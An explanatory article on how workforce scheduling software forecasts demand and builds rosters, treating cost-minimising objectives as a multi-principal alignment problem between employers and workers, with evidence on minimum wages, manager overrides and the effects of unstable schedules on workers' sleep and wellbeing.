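# Aligning workforce scheduling algorithms with the people being scheduled

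## How does software decide who works when?

A scheduling algorithm is software that decides who works when, or which worker is offered which task. Shops, hospitals, call centres and delivery platforms use it alongside a human manager or in place of one. The software forecasts how much work is coming, calculates how many people are needed, and assigns workers to shifts. For hourly workers, the schedule also determines how much they earn, when they go to bed, and whether they have time to fetch a child from school.

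In artificial intelligence research, alignment means getting a system to pursue what the people it serves actually want. This is more difficult when the system has several principals, meaning people or bodies whose interests it ought to serve, and their preferences conflict. That problem is called multi-principal alignment, and scheduling software is an everyday example. An employer wants low costs and short queues. Workers want hours they can live with, and they don't all want the same ones. Legislators add rules about rest and notice. The problem is hard to discuss without knowing what the software computes.

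*AI in human resource management*, a working paper for the International Labour Organization (Berg and Johnston, 2025), traces the mathematics of scheduling software to Critical Path Analysis, a method from the 1950s for ordering the jobs in a large project so that it finishes on time at the lowest cost. Its inventors already had computers in mind. The goal is still largely to make the best use of resources within a given set of constraints, but computers can now handle far more constraints and recalculate during the day.

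### From forecast to roster

Retail shows the whole process most clearly. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* (Cohen et al., 2026) describes shop scheduling as a large stochastic optimisation problem. It is stochastic because retailers can't know exactly how many customers will come in a given hour, or which staff will quit, fall ill or arrive late. Most large retailers use a workforce management system to handle this uncertainty. The software plans the schedule, tracks attendance and produces reports for payroll and legal compliance.

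Scheduling software starts by forecasting demand. According to Berg and Johnston, the most basic systems in the service sector predict staffing needs from past ones, while more advanced systems also account for outside events and adapt as they happen. The rise in grocery shopping outside office hours is easy to predict, but the extra taxi rides that come with rain are much harder.

Next, the system converts the forecast into a number of staff for each interval of the day, often an hour or a quarter of an hour. Suppose a supermarket expects 80 customers at the tills between noon and one, and the system allows three minutes for each. That makes 240 minutes of work, or four cashiers working without a pause. If the allowance is two and a quarter minutes, the same 80 customers need only three cashiers. The allowance therefore determines how hard people work before the software assigns anyone to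 a shift. Employers can also set budgets at about the same point. According to the documentation of Workday, a vendor of personnel software, users can scale the forecast with multipliers for seasons and special events, set labour budgets by the day or week, and then press a button to turn the forecast into labour demand.

The system then has a curve of required staff over the day, which it must cover with shifts. After that it assigns people to the shifts, subject to their skills, their stated availability and the legal limits on their hours. A program can in principle build the shifts and assign the people in one calculation, but the combined problem grows fast. Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning*, had a similar difficulty in a car-parts case, where they had to assign products to machines and workers to those machines. When they tried to solve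 everything together over several days, the solver often returned no workable plan in a practical time, so they scheduled the products first and fitted the workers in afterwards. As a result, a worker's preferences can influence which machine that person operates, but the production times and the shift plan are already fixed.

The employer then publishes the schedule, weeks or days before its first shift. This period is called advance notice. The forecast keeps improving as the shifts approach, which gives the employer a reason to publish later.

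Managers or the software can still change a schedule after it is published. On the day, they compare actual demand with the forecast and may lengthen shifts, cancel them or call people in. Just-in-time scheduling means setting and changing shifts at short notice so that staffing follows expected demand. Its most open-ended form is the on-call shift, for which a worker must stay available without knowing whether there will be any work.

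The interpreting company LanguageLine Solutions is a recent example of these last steps. *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (Huo, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes the company's switch in 2025 to software from the vendor NiCE to forecast call volume, set schedules and monitor events such as bad weather and travel disruption. Interpreters who had worked regular weeks began to find unpaid "mandatory involuntary time off" in their schedules. One of them, Yves Valerus, sometimes saw a normal Friday on her schedule on Thursday morning, then found it gone by the end of Thursday's shift. At other times, the rest of her day's work disappeared while she was at lunch. A colleague described seven hours off followed by an hour and a half of work in the evening. LanguageLine attributed the changes to lower call volumes than it had expected,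 acknowledged that schedules had been "more unpredictable than normal", and said it was recalibrating the system for stability. Because the fall in business and the new software arrived together, the case can't separate their effects, but it does show how finely such a system can divide a working day when nothing prevents it.

### The optimisation problem

Building shifts and assigning people is, formally, a problem of choosing the cheapest schedule among all permitted ones. A standard way to write it is:

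minimise  Σᵢ Σₛ cᵢₛ xᵢₛ + p Σₜ uₜ + Σₖ qₖ vₖ

subject to  Σᵢ Σₛ aₛₜ xᵢₛ + uₜ ≥ dₜ  for every interval t,

with  xᵢₛ equal to 0 or 1,  uₜ ≥ 0  and  vₖ ≥ 0.

The letter i stands for a worker, s for a possible shift (say Tuesday, 10:00 to 18:00) and t for an interval of the day. The software chooses the value of each binary variable xᵢₛ, which is 1 if worker i works shift s and 0 if not. A roster is a complete list of these values.

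The top line is the objective function, the quantity the optimiser minimises. Its first term is the wage bill, where cᵢₛ is the cost of having worker i on shift s. The second term penalises understaffing, because otherwise the optimiser would minimise the wage bill by scheduling nobody. In this term, uₜ is the number of people missing in interval t, and p is the penalty for each missing person.

The line below it connects the roster to the forecast. The required staff in interval t is dₜ, and aₛₜ equals 1 if shift s covers that interval, so the double sum counts the people present. The number of people present plus the number missing must be at least dₜ.

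Other rules are either hard or soft constraints. No schedule may break a hard constraint. Typically, these require that nobody works two shifts at once, that xᵢₛ is 0 wherever worker i is unavailable, and that a worker's weekly hours stay below a legal limit. A schedule may break a soft constraint at a stated penalty. The third term of the objective adds up these penalties, where vₖ measures how far the roster breaks soft rule k and qₖ is the penalty per unit. Workers' preferences, if a firm includes them at all, are usually soft constraints.

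A "clopening" is a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next morning. A firm can forbid clopenings outright, which is a hard constraint, or attach a penalty to each one. If the penalty is $20, the optimiser will schedule a clopening whenever doing so saves more than $20 elsewhere. If the firm does neither, a clopening adds nothing to the schedule's calculated cost, even if the worker gets very little sleep.

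With 20 workers, seven days, and 20 possible shifts or a day off for each worker each day, there are 21 to the power of 140 possible rosters, roughly a 1 followed by 185 zeros. Solvers avoid checking each one by ruling out whole groups at a time, for instance when even the best roster in a group would score worse than one already found. For large problems, they often return a good roster within a time limit instead of continuing until they find the best one. An "optimal" roster is therefore the best, or close to the best, only for the objective and forecast the solver was given.

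### A shop with a lunchtime peak

A small example shows how the wage term affects people's shifts. A shop needs two people from 10:00 to 18:00, except between 12:00 and 14:00, when it is busiest and needs four. Everyone earns $16 an hour. Two employees work the full eight hours, and two more work only the two-hour peak. Together they work 20 hours, which costs the shop $320.

If a new rule requires every shift to last at least four hours and the two full-day shifts stay as they are, each of the two extra people must stay for four hours although the shop needs them for two. Paid hours rise to 24 and the daily cost rises to $384, which is $64 more than without the rule. An optimiser without the rule will always choose the two-hour shifts.

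If nothing protects the full-day shifts, however, the optimiser can satisfy the four-hour rule at no extra cost. It schedules two people from 10:00 to 14:00 and two from 12:00 to 18:00, which covers the requirement exactly with 20 paid hours. This brings the cost back to $320 and eliminates the two-hour shifts, but it also eliminates both eight-hour jobs.

| Minimum shift length | Lowest cost if two people keep 8-hour shifts | Lowest cost if all shifts can change |
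|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $320 | $320 |
| 4 hours | $384 | $320 |
| 6 hours | $448 | $384 |
| 8 hours | $512 | $512 |

A minimum shift length reduces the set of permitted rosters, and the cheapest roster in the smaller set can never be cheaper than the cheapest in the full set. With a flat hourly wage, allowing short shifts can therefore lower the cost of the best roster but never raise it. Short shifts save money when demand has sharp peaks, but long shifts can cover steady demand at no extra cost. Minimising cost therefore favours short shifts on days with sharp peaks, unless a rule forbids them or the objective includes a term that makes them expensive.

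In the same shop, with the two full days fixed and a four-hour minimum shift, one extra person costs $64 and removes two hours of being one person short. The optimiser will add that person only if the understaffing penalty, p, is above $32 per missing person-hour. If two-hour shifts are allowed, the extra person costs $32 and the threshold drops to $16. So whoever sets p is deciding how long customers queue and how hard the two people on the floor have to work. That person is usually guessing, because tills don't record sales lost to queues.

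### Rosters and dispatch

The discussion so far has concerned rosters, which assign a known group of workers to shifts over a period fixed in advance. Workers are ordinarily paid for those shifts whether or not customers turn up. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms mostly use dispatch instead. When a task arrives, the software picks a worker who is logged in and nearby, and that worker accepts or refuses. Each decision takes seconds and covers a single trip or delivery, and there is no schedule to publish.

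The mathematics also changes, because a dispatcher has to assign each order without knowing what comes next. Suppose courier A is two minutes from a new order and courier B is three minutes away. A rule that always picks the nearest courier sends A. A minute later, a second order comes in, two minutes from where A was waiting and ten minutes from B. B has to take it, so the two trips to the pick-up points total twelve minutes. If the dispatcher had known about both orders at the start, it would have sent B to the first and A to the second, for a total of five minutes. A platform can narrow this gap by briefly holding orders and matching them in batches, or by forecasting where new ones will appear, but can't eliminate it.

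Dispatch also differs because workers can refuse jobs. Each acceptance or rejection shows what a worker will do and for how much, and Berg and Johnston describe how platforms can use that data to set individual pay, a practice covered with the evidence on gig work. Rosters produce far less such data.

Many employees now have both a roster that sets their hours and a form of dispatch that assigns their tasks during those hours. Berg and Johnston describe airports that use live aircraft data to direct baggage handlers to their next job, restaurant systems that balance work between kitchen staff using target times for each dish, and hotels that allocate cleaning by software. Some designs leave workers more choice than others. BT Group, the British telecommunications company, replaced allocation by managers with a system that shows qualified field technicians a list of recommended jobs to choose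 from. BT built it in-house with the technicians' input because it expected people in the field to meet problems the code had not covered.

### Who makes the choices inside a firm

Several people, who seldom work in the same building, make the decisions that lead to a cut in someone's hours, though people commonly say "the algorithm" did it.

The vendor writes the model and decides which terms and constraints it can contain. Berg and Johnston note that firms buying off-the-shelf systems may have little ability to adapt them, and may understand them poorly because vendors guard their code as intellectual property. Head office then typically sets the budgets, staffing standards and penalties. It also disrupts schedules through decisions that seem unrelated to them. Equitable Growth's *How corporate headquarters could support store managers in providing predictable work schedules* cites research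 at the clothing chain Gap, where late changes to shipments, unexpected sales and visits by executives made it harder for managers to plan ahead. One manager had four days' notice of such a visit and had to add 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare the shop. A better forecasting model would not have helped, because the extra work came from a decision made at headquarters.

In many chains, store managers can override the schedules their software generates. Cohen et al. report that they do so frequently, and that the evidence links these overrides to higher labour productivity. The first chapter of Kwon's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, examines how this can happen with a tool that forecasts demand and schedules labour. Cohen et al.'s explanation is that managers have information the system lacks about local conditions and about what each employee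 can do, especially new hires. This is an association, and good managers may both override more and run better shops. But it counts against the idea that a firm gets the most out of such software by following it exactly.

In that research, managers also distinguish between constraints they must respect and those they can bend, which can work against workers. Many final schedules break the availability limits recorded in the system. Some employees presumably welcome this, such as someone who listed Tuesdays as impossible but is glad of the extra hours this week. Others may have felt unable to refuse. The records look the same in both cases. Even when the software treats an availability limit as fixed, the manager can decide when to break it.

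Carlos Aramayo, a hotel workers' union leader whom Huo quotes, told the US Senate that the outcomes of room-cleaning software "are management decisions". He is right about responsibility in general, but finding the responsible manager can be harder than his statement implies. *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, an OECD brief, reports on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. Among those using software to direct, monitor or evaluate staff, 28 per cent named unclear accountability for wrong decisions as a problem, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic.

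### How common the software is, and what AI adds

Scheduling software is a form of algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or pay for work. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that 24 per cent of EU workers have their shifts or rosters allocated automatically and 21 per cent have their tasks allocated that way. The survey ran in 2024 and 2025 and, according to the European Commission (2025), covered more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states. Automated direction of work was most common in transport and also common in health and manufacturing.

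Other surveys give quite different impressions. The OECD brief reports that 90 per cent of firms in the United States have at least one tool for instructing workers, compared with an average of 69 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 25 per cent in Japan. "Instructing" covers four uses, including allocating schedules, and the brief does not report them separately. The OECD also acknowledges that its definition is very wide. By contrast, Eurofound's *A new world of work*, which presents the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, calls the use of software to allocate tasks, monitor performance and determine working times "still rather limited".

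These results are less contradictory than they look, because a firm counts as an adopter if it has one tool in one department, whereas a survey of workers counts only the people the tool reaches. Workers may also not know whether a program or a supervisor wrote their rota. The most direct estimate available for scheduling alone is about a quarter of EU workers. The OECD figure for the United States shows that software-directed work is normal in firms, but not how many people have their hours set by software. Cohen et al. put the world market for workforce management systems at $8 billion to $9 billion a year.

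None of this requires artificial intelligence. The Joint Research Centre's definition covers any programmed procedure, and the optimisation problem above needs no machine learning. AI is mostly used for tasks around that problem. Cohen et al. say many systems now use machine learning to forecast demand. They also see uses for AI in predicting from past attendance who is likely to be late or absent, and in an assistant that takes instructions in ordinary language, so that an employee can type "no evenings while my mother is in hospital" and a manager can ask why Saturday looks understaffed. The consultancy Deloitte, which sells advice on such projects, reports that leading retailers use AI to rank the day's tasks and cut administrative work, and that most retailers go no further.

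The language assistant could matter most to workers, since it makes it easy to tell the system things that managers used to keep in their heads. A request for no evenings affects the roster only if it becomes a constraint or a term in the optimisation's objective, and then only as strongly as the penalty attached to it. The effect of an absence forecast also depends on how it is used, since a manager can use the same forecast to arrange cover for a parent whose child is often ill or to give that parent fewer shifts.

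## Whose interests does the schedule serve, and why are workers' costs left out?

In law and economics, a principal is someone on whose behalf another person acts, such as a lawyer's client. Much discussion of AI alignment is about whether a system does what a single principal wants. In multi-principal alignment, following instructions well isn't enough, because the principals' instructions conflict. Someone has to decide whose preferences count, how much weight each gets, and who gives way when no schedule satisfies everyone.

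### Who has a stake in a roster

A shop's owners want profit. Its manager wants to meet the targets set by head office and get through Saturday without a crisis. Customers want short queues. The staff want enough hours, at times they can manage, with enough notice to plan.

Owners and managers can want different rosters, even though both count as "the employer". BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, drawing on reporting by Business Insider, describes Amazon managers who distrusted a staffing algorithm because it seemed to leave their areas understaffed. Many found loopholes to add staff hours.

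Workers disagree with each other too. A student may want the evening shifts that a parent dreads, and someone in debt may want every available hour. They also compete for the same good shifts. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* (2020) describes two hypothetical sales staff, Brandon and Dennis, who are both free during the busiest hours. The software could assign those hours at random, or it could give them to whoever has sold more in the past, which should raise revenue. Either rule leaves one of them with the quiet shift, so a designer who promises to serve "the workers" still has to decide how to choose between them.

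The optimiser accounts for the employer's interests through the wage bill, and for customers' interests through the understaffing penalty, to the extent that queues reduce sales. It accounts for workers' interests only through legal limits, their stated availability and any soft constraints the firm adds. It usually leaves out the money a worker has already paid a babysitter for a shift that the manager then cancels.

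Supplying data to a system doesn't make someone its principal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Massachusetts built an algorithm and job portal to send nursing staff to understaffed care homes. The system used each home's vacancies and urgency, the nurses' locations and availability, and the state's matching rules, and it raised the ratio of staff to residents. The people involved credited close collaboration between nursing homes, policymakers and developers but, as Berg and Johnston point out, did not mention the nurses.

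### Is a cost-minimising scheduler misaligned?

The argument that it is goes like this:

1. Workers' interests in the schedule count for something in themselves.
2. An optimiser ranks rosters only by its objective function and its constraints.
3. The usual objective contains the employer's costs and few of the workers' costs.
4. Some scheduling decisions save the employer less than they cost the workers.
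5. So the optimiser will make such decisions whenever no constraint forbids them.

Suppose a shop sends a worker home four hours early on a slow day. At $16 an hour, it saves $64 in wages and loses perhaps $10 worth of restocking, so it gains $54. The worker loses $64 in pay and the $40 she already spent on child care, and gets an unplanned free afternoon that she values at $20. She is $84 worse off, so she and the shop together are $30 worse off. If the scheduling algorithm's objective includes only the shop's $54 gain, sending her home is the optimal decision.

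By construction, an optimiser ranks rosters only by its objective and constraints. Firms differ in how much of the harm to workers their objectives leave out, but Berg and Johnston conclude from their review of personnel software that "reductive or poorly aligned objectives" are frequent. Some cancelled shifts do no net harm, because some workers are delighted to go home. The argument holds even if only some cases are harmful, and better software makes those cases more common because it finds many small savings that a manager scheduling by hand misses.

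The main dispute is over whether workers are principals at all, meaning people whose interests the scheduler should serve. The objection is that the employer bought the software, so it should serve the employer, just as an accountant is not misaligned for failing to maximise the government's tax revenue. On this view, a scheduler that minimises labour costs is perfectly aligned, and the workers are third parties affected by it. If they do badly, the fault lies in their weak bargaining power or in the law, and the remedy would be a union, a statute or a tighter labour market. People who hold this view would say that calling the problem misalignment misrepresents an ordinary conflict of interest as a technical fault.

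A scheduling system is always aligned with someone in particular, so it can suit the owner and still fail the staff. A better model doesn't give workers any power, because even if a vendor includes a term for stable hours in the objective, the employer can set its weight to zero.

But the comparison with the accountant fails because the scheduler directs the workers whose standing is in question, whereas the accountant does not direct the government. Workers are parties to the employment contract that the roster carries out, and they have legal rights, such as limits on their hours, regardless of who paid for the software.

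Stronger rights wouldn't solve the design problem either. The City of Toronto's long-term care homes already had seniority rules for allocating nurses' shifts when a team began building a scheduling tool for them. *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes* (2021) reports that the team drew on existing documents and interviews with nurse managers, nurses and scheduling clerks, and found that people disagreed about when managers could relax the rules and which rules took priority. Somebody still had to decide what the nurses' rights meant as constraints. Bargaining power and law largely determine whose interests get into the software, but alignment work is needed to represent those interests accurately.

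Workers who can't manage their schedules quit, turn up late or call in sick, all of which costs the employer money. A scheduler that ignores those costs may serve even the employer poorly.

### Why would a firm ignore costs that come back to it?

One possible reason workers' costs are left out is that firms' records don't show them. Payroll software records every hour of labour saved, but no system records that a cashier quit in June because of her shifts in April. Kwon argues in another chapter of the dissertation on retail labour that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to demand while raising lateness and absence. The benefit appears in this week's labour figures, but the lateness and absence come later and look like a problem with unreliable staff. If this is the explanation, firms are making a mistake, and better measurement should help. Equitable Growth's *New research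 explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers' productivity* summarises a trial at the clothing chain Gap that lends some support to this explanation, since steadier schedules there improved sales and saved labour.

Another possibility is that the person making the schedule answers for only some of the costs. In *The Real Effects of Fair Workweek Laws on Work Schedules*, Kwon and Raman studied seven large retailers that use the same commercial AI scheduling tool. (Kwon has disclosed consulting pay from some of the retailers' suppliers, though none from the retailers themselves.) Corporate officers at these firms set each store's labour budget several quarters ahead. A manager who had 400 hours for the week, had used 340 by Friday night and needed 80 for the weekend would have to cut 20 hours from somebody. If the money for recruiting replacements comes from a different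 budget, or from next year's, the cut looks free to her even when it is expensive for the company.

Market power is a less comfortable explanation because it doesn't require anyone to be making a mistake. The firm bears some of the worker's cost only if she acts on it, for example by quitting. Suppose that sending her home early raises the chance that she quits by half a percentage point, and that replacing her would cost $3,000. The expected cost to the firm is $15. It still gains $39 from a decision that costs her $84, so a firm with perfect data on turnover would do the same thing. Where other jobs are scarce, she is even less likely to quit. Only a rule, a negotiated agreement or a better job elsewhere would change the result.

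Defenders of flexible scheduling argue that firms do take workers' costs into account. Labour is a large part of what a shop or restaurant spends, and neither customers nor staff turn up exactly as expected. Brookings' *How to design predictable scheduling laws* explains that just-in-time scheduling helps such firms cope with both problems using fewer hours of labour. If workers dislike it, defenders say, firms with bad schedules have to pay more to attract them, and the people who accept are those who would rather have the extra money than a better schedule. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage differential.

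Even if that is true, it doesn't fully fix the objective function. Higher hourly pay may compensate workers for the average nuisance of a job, but once the wage is set, the optimiser gives no weight to the harm of cancelling a worker's Friday shift and will cancel it to save a few dollars.

Farkas (2025), in *The Economic Incidence of Schedule Unpredictability in Hourly Work*, puts the compensation argument into a small model. A firm first tells a worker to expect hₑ hours. It then learns how busy the day is and chooses the hours actually worked, h₂. The worker dislikes changes in either direction, by an amount γ(h₂ − hₑ)², and the firm has to pay enough to make up for it. The change that maximises the firm's profit is

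h₂ − hₑ = pε / [2(γ + pb)]

where ε is the surprise in how productive the day is, p is the price of what the firm sells, and b measures how fast extra hours lose their value. Take a slow day on which pε is −8, and let pb be 1. If the worker doesn't mind changes (γ = 0), the firm cuts four hours. If γ is 1 it cuts two, and if γ is 3 it cuts one. A firm that has to pay for the changes makes fewer of them.

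A minimum wage can break that link. If the law raises pay above what the firm would otherwise have had to offer, the worker prefers this job to her alternatives, and the firm can cut more of her hours on slow days before she quits. The model therefore predicts that schedules will become less predictable after the minimum wage rises, especially where unemployment is high.

### Records from small shops and restaurants

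Farkas tested these predictions on records from Homebase, which provides scheduling and payroll software to small businesses. The sample covers about 865,000 employees at some 34,500 US restaurants, cafés and shops, mostly in food and drink, between 2016 and 2022. Unusually, the records include both the hours each person was scheduled to work, as of one day before a shift, and the hours they actually worked.

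The two differed by about 1.3 hours a day on average, and workers more often lost hours than gained them. People typically worked three or four days a week, but over a month most of them worked on five or six different weekdays. To see whether someone could learn to predict the pattern, Farkas trained a machine learning model to predict a worker's scheduled hours for the next day from the previous two weeks of schedules, the weather, pay and other details. Its typical error was 1.84 hours, more than a quarter of a normal shift.

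The raw figures give little support to the idea that higher wages compensate workers for unpredictable hours. Employees in their first three months earned $10.82 an hour and had the most variable weekly hours, while those with over a year in the job earned $11.90 and had the steadiest. Employees with unpredictable hours were also more likely to leave the following month, but their hourly wage had little bearing on whether they left. This evidence isn't decisive, because experienced workers may be able to command both better pay and better hours. A fairer test needs a change in a firm's circumstances that doesn't change who works there.

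Weather is one such thing. Farkas compared hours on hot, cold and wet days with hours on dry, mild ones, allowing for differences between workers and for county, month and industry. The gap between scheduled and worked hours was 10 to 15 per cent larger on days below 30°F and 10 to 38 per cent larger in heavy rain, but only about 1 per cent larger on days in the nineties. An increase of 15 per cent on 1.3 hours is only 12 minutes, but that average can include people whose shifts didn't change and a few who lost an afternoon. Some staff may also have chosen to stay at home. To check this, Farkas looked separately at the tenth of businesses with the steadiest weekly hours and found that schedules there generally changed less in bad weather. That suggests employers caused at least part of the change.

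The other test uses minimum-wage rises of more than a dollar in eight states between 2017 and 2022. Farkas followed workers there before and after each rise and compared them with workers in states that had no such rise at the time.

| Outcome | Change after the minimum-wage rise |
|---|---|
| Average hourly pay | up $0.25 to $0.30 |
| Weekly hours worked | no significant change |
| Daily gap between scheduled and worked hours | up about 6 minutes |
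| Scheduled hours that workers lost, per week | up about 45 minutes |
| Similarity of hours from week to week | down about 20% |
| Standard deviation of weekly hours over four weeks | up nearly 4 hours, or about 100% |
| Rate at which employees left | up about 5% |

The paper's headline finding, that unpredictability rose by 20 per cent, refers to how similar hours are from one week to the next. Farkas measured this by autocorrelation, which is high when long weeks tend to follow long weeks. This measure is unreliable over only four weeks. Before the rises it was −0.25, the average that the standard formula gives for four weeks of purely random hours, so it is hard to say what a fall of a fifth means in practice. The standard deviation, which is easier to interpret, roughly doubled.

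Bad weather also disrupted schedules more after the rises, adding 8 to 17 minutes to the daily gap on days of extreme temperature. As the model predicts, weekly hours became most variable in counties with high unemployment, but that difference wasn't statistically significant, so it is only suggestive evidence for market power.

Farkas then estimated what the change cost workers, valuing an uncertain hour at between a third and three quarters of the hourly wage. Counting only last-minute changes, the cost is $1 to $2.20 a week, or 10 to 22 per cent of the pay gain, which Farkas puts at about $10. Counting the extra variation from week to week, the cost is $13 to $30, which would leave workers worse off than before the rise. The smaller estimate is easier to defend. The larger one treats four more hours of standard deviation as four lost hours a week, which seems too strong, because someone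 who works 28 hours instead of 24 hasn't lost four hours and may have wanted the extra time.

Irregular hours don't seem to be mainly the result of workers' own tastes, or of habits such as swapping shifts and arriving late. Farkas studied 14,147 workers who moved between almost 5,000 businesses in the data, and to a large extent they didn't carry irregularity with them to the next job. When workers left one of the most unpredictable employers for one of the steadiest, the gaps between their scheduled and worked hours fell sharply, and the reverse happened to those moving the other way. Differences between businesses accounted for 42 per cent of the variation in these gaps, and differences between workers for 34 per cent, though the method tends to overstate both shares when there are only about three movers per business, as there were here. It also can't rule out that some workers took steadier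 jobs because they had come to want steadier hours.

So wages and schedules do trade off against each other, as the compensation view holds, but here the trade-off followed a change in the law that neither side had negotiated. It may also be specific to small firms. When the minimum wage in Los Angeles rose from $15 to $16.04 in July 2022, Kwon and Raman found no effect on advance notice at the large retailers they studied. Fewer than 6 per cent of the Los Angeles workers whose pay they could see earned the minimum, and the stores' labour budgets grew automatically with wages. The two results can also both be right because advance notice differs from variation in hours.

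### Wrong records and managers' overrides

Even a scheduler with a perfectly fair objective would produce bad rosters from bad data, and the records of when people can work are often wrong. *Designing Fair AI for Managing Employees in Organizations* suggests that staff might claim to be free only at peak times to compete for the best shifts. When the care homes first asked the Toronto nurses to rank their available shifts, the nurses marked most of them as "most preferred", possibly because they feared that low rankings would bring them fewer shifts. Some handed in their forms late, so nurse managers had to use old availability data without rankings. With data like this, the optimiser would treat some inconvenient hours as convenient, or some workable hours as impossible.

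Managers' overrides can correct such errors. Indeavor's *AI Powered Analytics*, a blog post from a scheduling software vendor, cites Harvard research in which managers changed 84 per cent of 99 million AI-generated shifts. Indeavor takes this as proof of bad data. It may be, but a count of overrides doesn't distinguish correcting a wrong record from doing a friend a favour. It may also lump large changes together with small ones. Kwon and Raman's own measure of edits, for instance, includes every addition, deletion, change of start time and reassigned task.

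*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), a theoretical study, notes that human adjustments can improve a forecast when the algorithm's forecast is deficient or the person has important knowledge it lacks. A shop manager, for example, might know about a closed road or a cashier's exam week and override the software. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo (2022) studied this kind of intervention in retail in *Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions*.

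People also override algorithms for worse reasons. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* describes research in which planners reacted more strongly to errors in an AI forecast than to those in an equally good traditional forecast, though they intervened less as the algorithm improved. According to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, managers who could override a model for choosing shop stock tended to give in to pressure from independent store owners, which lowered forecasting quality. That research wasn't about rosters, but store managers also face pressure from head office and from persuasive employees, so the quietest workers may well end up with the worst shifts.

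Overrides can also keep the system from improving. At Amazon, according to BGR, managers changed the algorithm's recommendations so often that the company seemed to have trouble improving it. The tool at the retailers Kwon and Raman studied doesn't learn from overrides, so a manager who fixes the same mistake every week will find it again in the next draft. One study reviewed in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* suggests giving the algorithm a person's private information instead of their forecast. For a roster, this would mean entering the cashier's exam week as a constraint before the software runs, so that it can arrange everyone else's shifts around it.

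A manager's override that raises productivity may not help the person whose shift it changes. In Kwon and Raman's data, stores where managers made 10 per cent more edits gave roughly 1 per cent less notice. This is partly because they measure notice from the last change to a shift, so each later edit shortens it. Employees at these retailers see only the finished schedule, not the software's draft, so someone who loses a Friday shift can't tell whether the software or the manager removed it.

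In warehouses, where software tracks how workers spend their time, *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) found that workers' exposure to the algorithm depended heavily on their supervisor. One manager might ignore a discrepancy in the tracking data, while another might hold the worker strictly to account.

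## What do unstable schedules do to workers?

Schedules that change at short notice are normal in large American shops and restaurants. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports that 59 per cent of service workers in surveys from 2023 to 2025 regularly got their schedules less than two weeks ahead. Within a month, 63 per cent had an employer change the timing of a shift, 42 per cent worked a "clopening" (a closing shift followed by an opening shift the next day), 26 per cent worked on call and 15 per cent had a shift cancelled. Nearly nine in ten faced at least one of these practices.

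The figures come from the Shift Project, a survey of hourly workers that the two sociologists have run since 2016. The project's *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing* reports that 26 per cent of respondents worked on call in 2016–17, and *Losing sleep over work scheduling?* (Harknett, Schneider and Wolfe, 2020) reports the same share for 2018–19. Clopenings fell from 50 per cent to 45 and then 42, though the latest surveys also include logistics and hospitality workers, which may explain part of the fall. Respondents' schedules are much less predictable than most workers'. About a third of the 2016–17 respondents got less than a week's notice, compared with one in ten US workers overall in 2017, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019).

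The percentages don't measure how often workers faced these changes or whether they minded them. A worker counts towards the 63 per cent if her employer asked her even once that month to come in early, leave early or stay late, and some people are glad to stay late for the money. Someone who lost one shift also counts the same as someone who lost five.

### How the Shift Project finds its respondents

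Large surveys that ask about sleep have typically not asked about last-minute schedule changes, so the Shift Project recruits its own sample. It advertises on Facebook and Instagram to adults who work for particular large retail and food companies. Each advertisement names the company and shows a worker in a similar setting. It links to a 15-to-20-minute online questionnaire, after which respondents can enter a draw for an iPad. In the 2018–19 round, about 38,500 people started the questionnaire and about 16,000 gave complete answers.

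People who volunteer for a survey about their job may be unusually angry about it, which could inflate the prevalence figures. It would distort the link between schedules and sleep only if the combination of a bad schedule and poor sleep made people especially likely to respond. To check, the researchers ran pairs of advertisements with opposite messages, for instance about loving and hating one's job. The link was similar among the people each message recruited, and it changed little when the sample was reweighted to match service workers in a large government survey. Recruitment alone therefore probably doesn't explain the results. A harder problem to fix is that the same person reports both the schedule and the distress, and distressed workers may be more likely to remember cancelled shifts.

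### Sleep and psychological distress

The largest of these health studies used responses from the 27,792 workers surveyed in 2016–17. It compared people with and without each scheduling practice, holding constant their pay, usual hours, time in the job, education, household and other characteristics. Cancelled shifts had some of the strongest links to poor wellbeing. Among workers who had recently had a shift cancelled, 64 per cent were in distress, compared with less than half of the others. They were also more likely to report fair or poor sleep (82 per cent against 72) and unhappiness (43 per cent against 26). The threshold for distress was fairly low, covering anyone who felt things like nervousness or hopelessness, on average, somewhere between "a little" and "some" of the time, and 54 per cent of the whole sample met it.

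Equitable Growth's *New research shows links between the quality of U.S. retail workers' schedules* compares these results with pay. Workers who had not lost a shift were 16.9 percentage points more likely to be happy, while a rise in pay from $7.25 to $11.25 an hour was associated with a gain of only 1.4 points. This twelvefold difference may overstate how much schedules matter relative to pay, because a firm that cancels shifts may also be struggling or badly run, and make its staff unhappy in other ways. The survey also didn't ask workers to choose between a steadier schedule and the extra $4 an hour, which is worth $128 a week to someone who works 32 hours.

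In the 2018–19 study, workers rated their sleep from 1 (poor) to 4 (very good). Those who had worked a clopening or had a shift's timing changed scored about 0.19 points lower than similar workers who had not. This is equivalent to one worker in five rating their sleep a whole category lower, such as fair instead of good. The difference is 0.22 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a small effect. Workers who had been on call scored 0.12 points lower. Workers who experienced any of these practices also had more trouble falling asleep, woke more often in the night and felt more tired in the morning.

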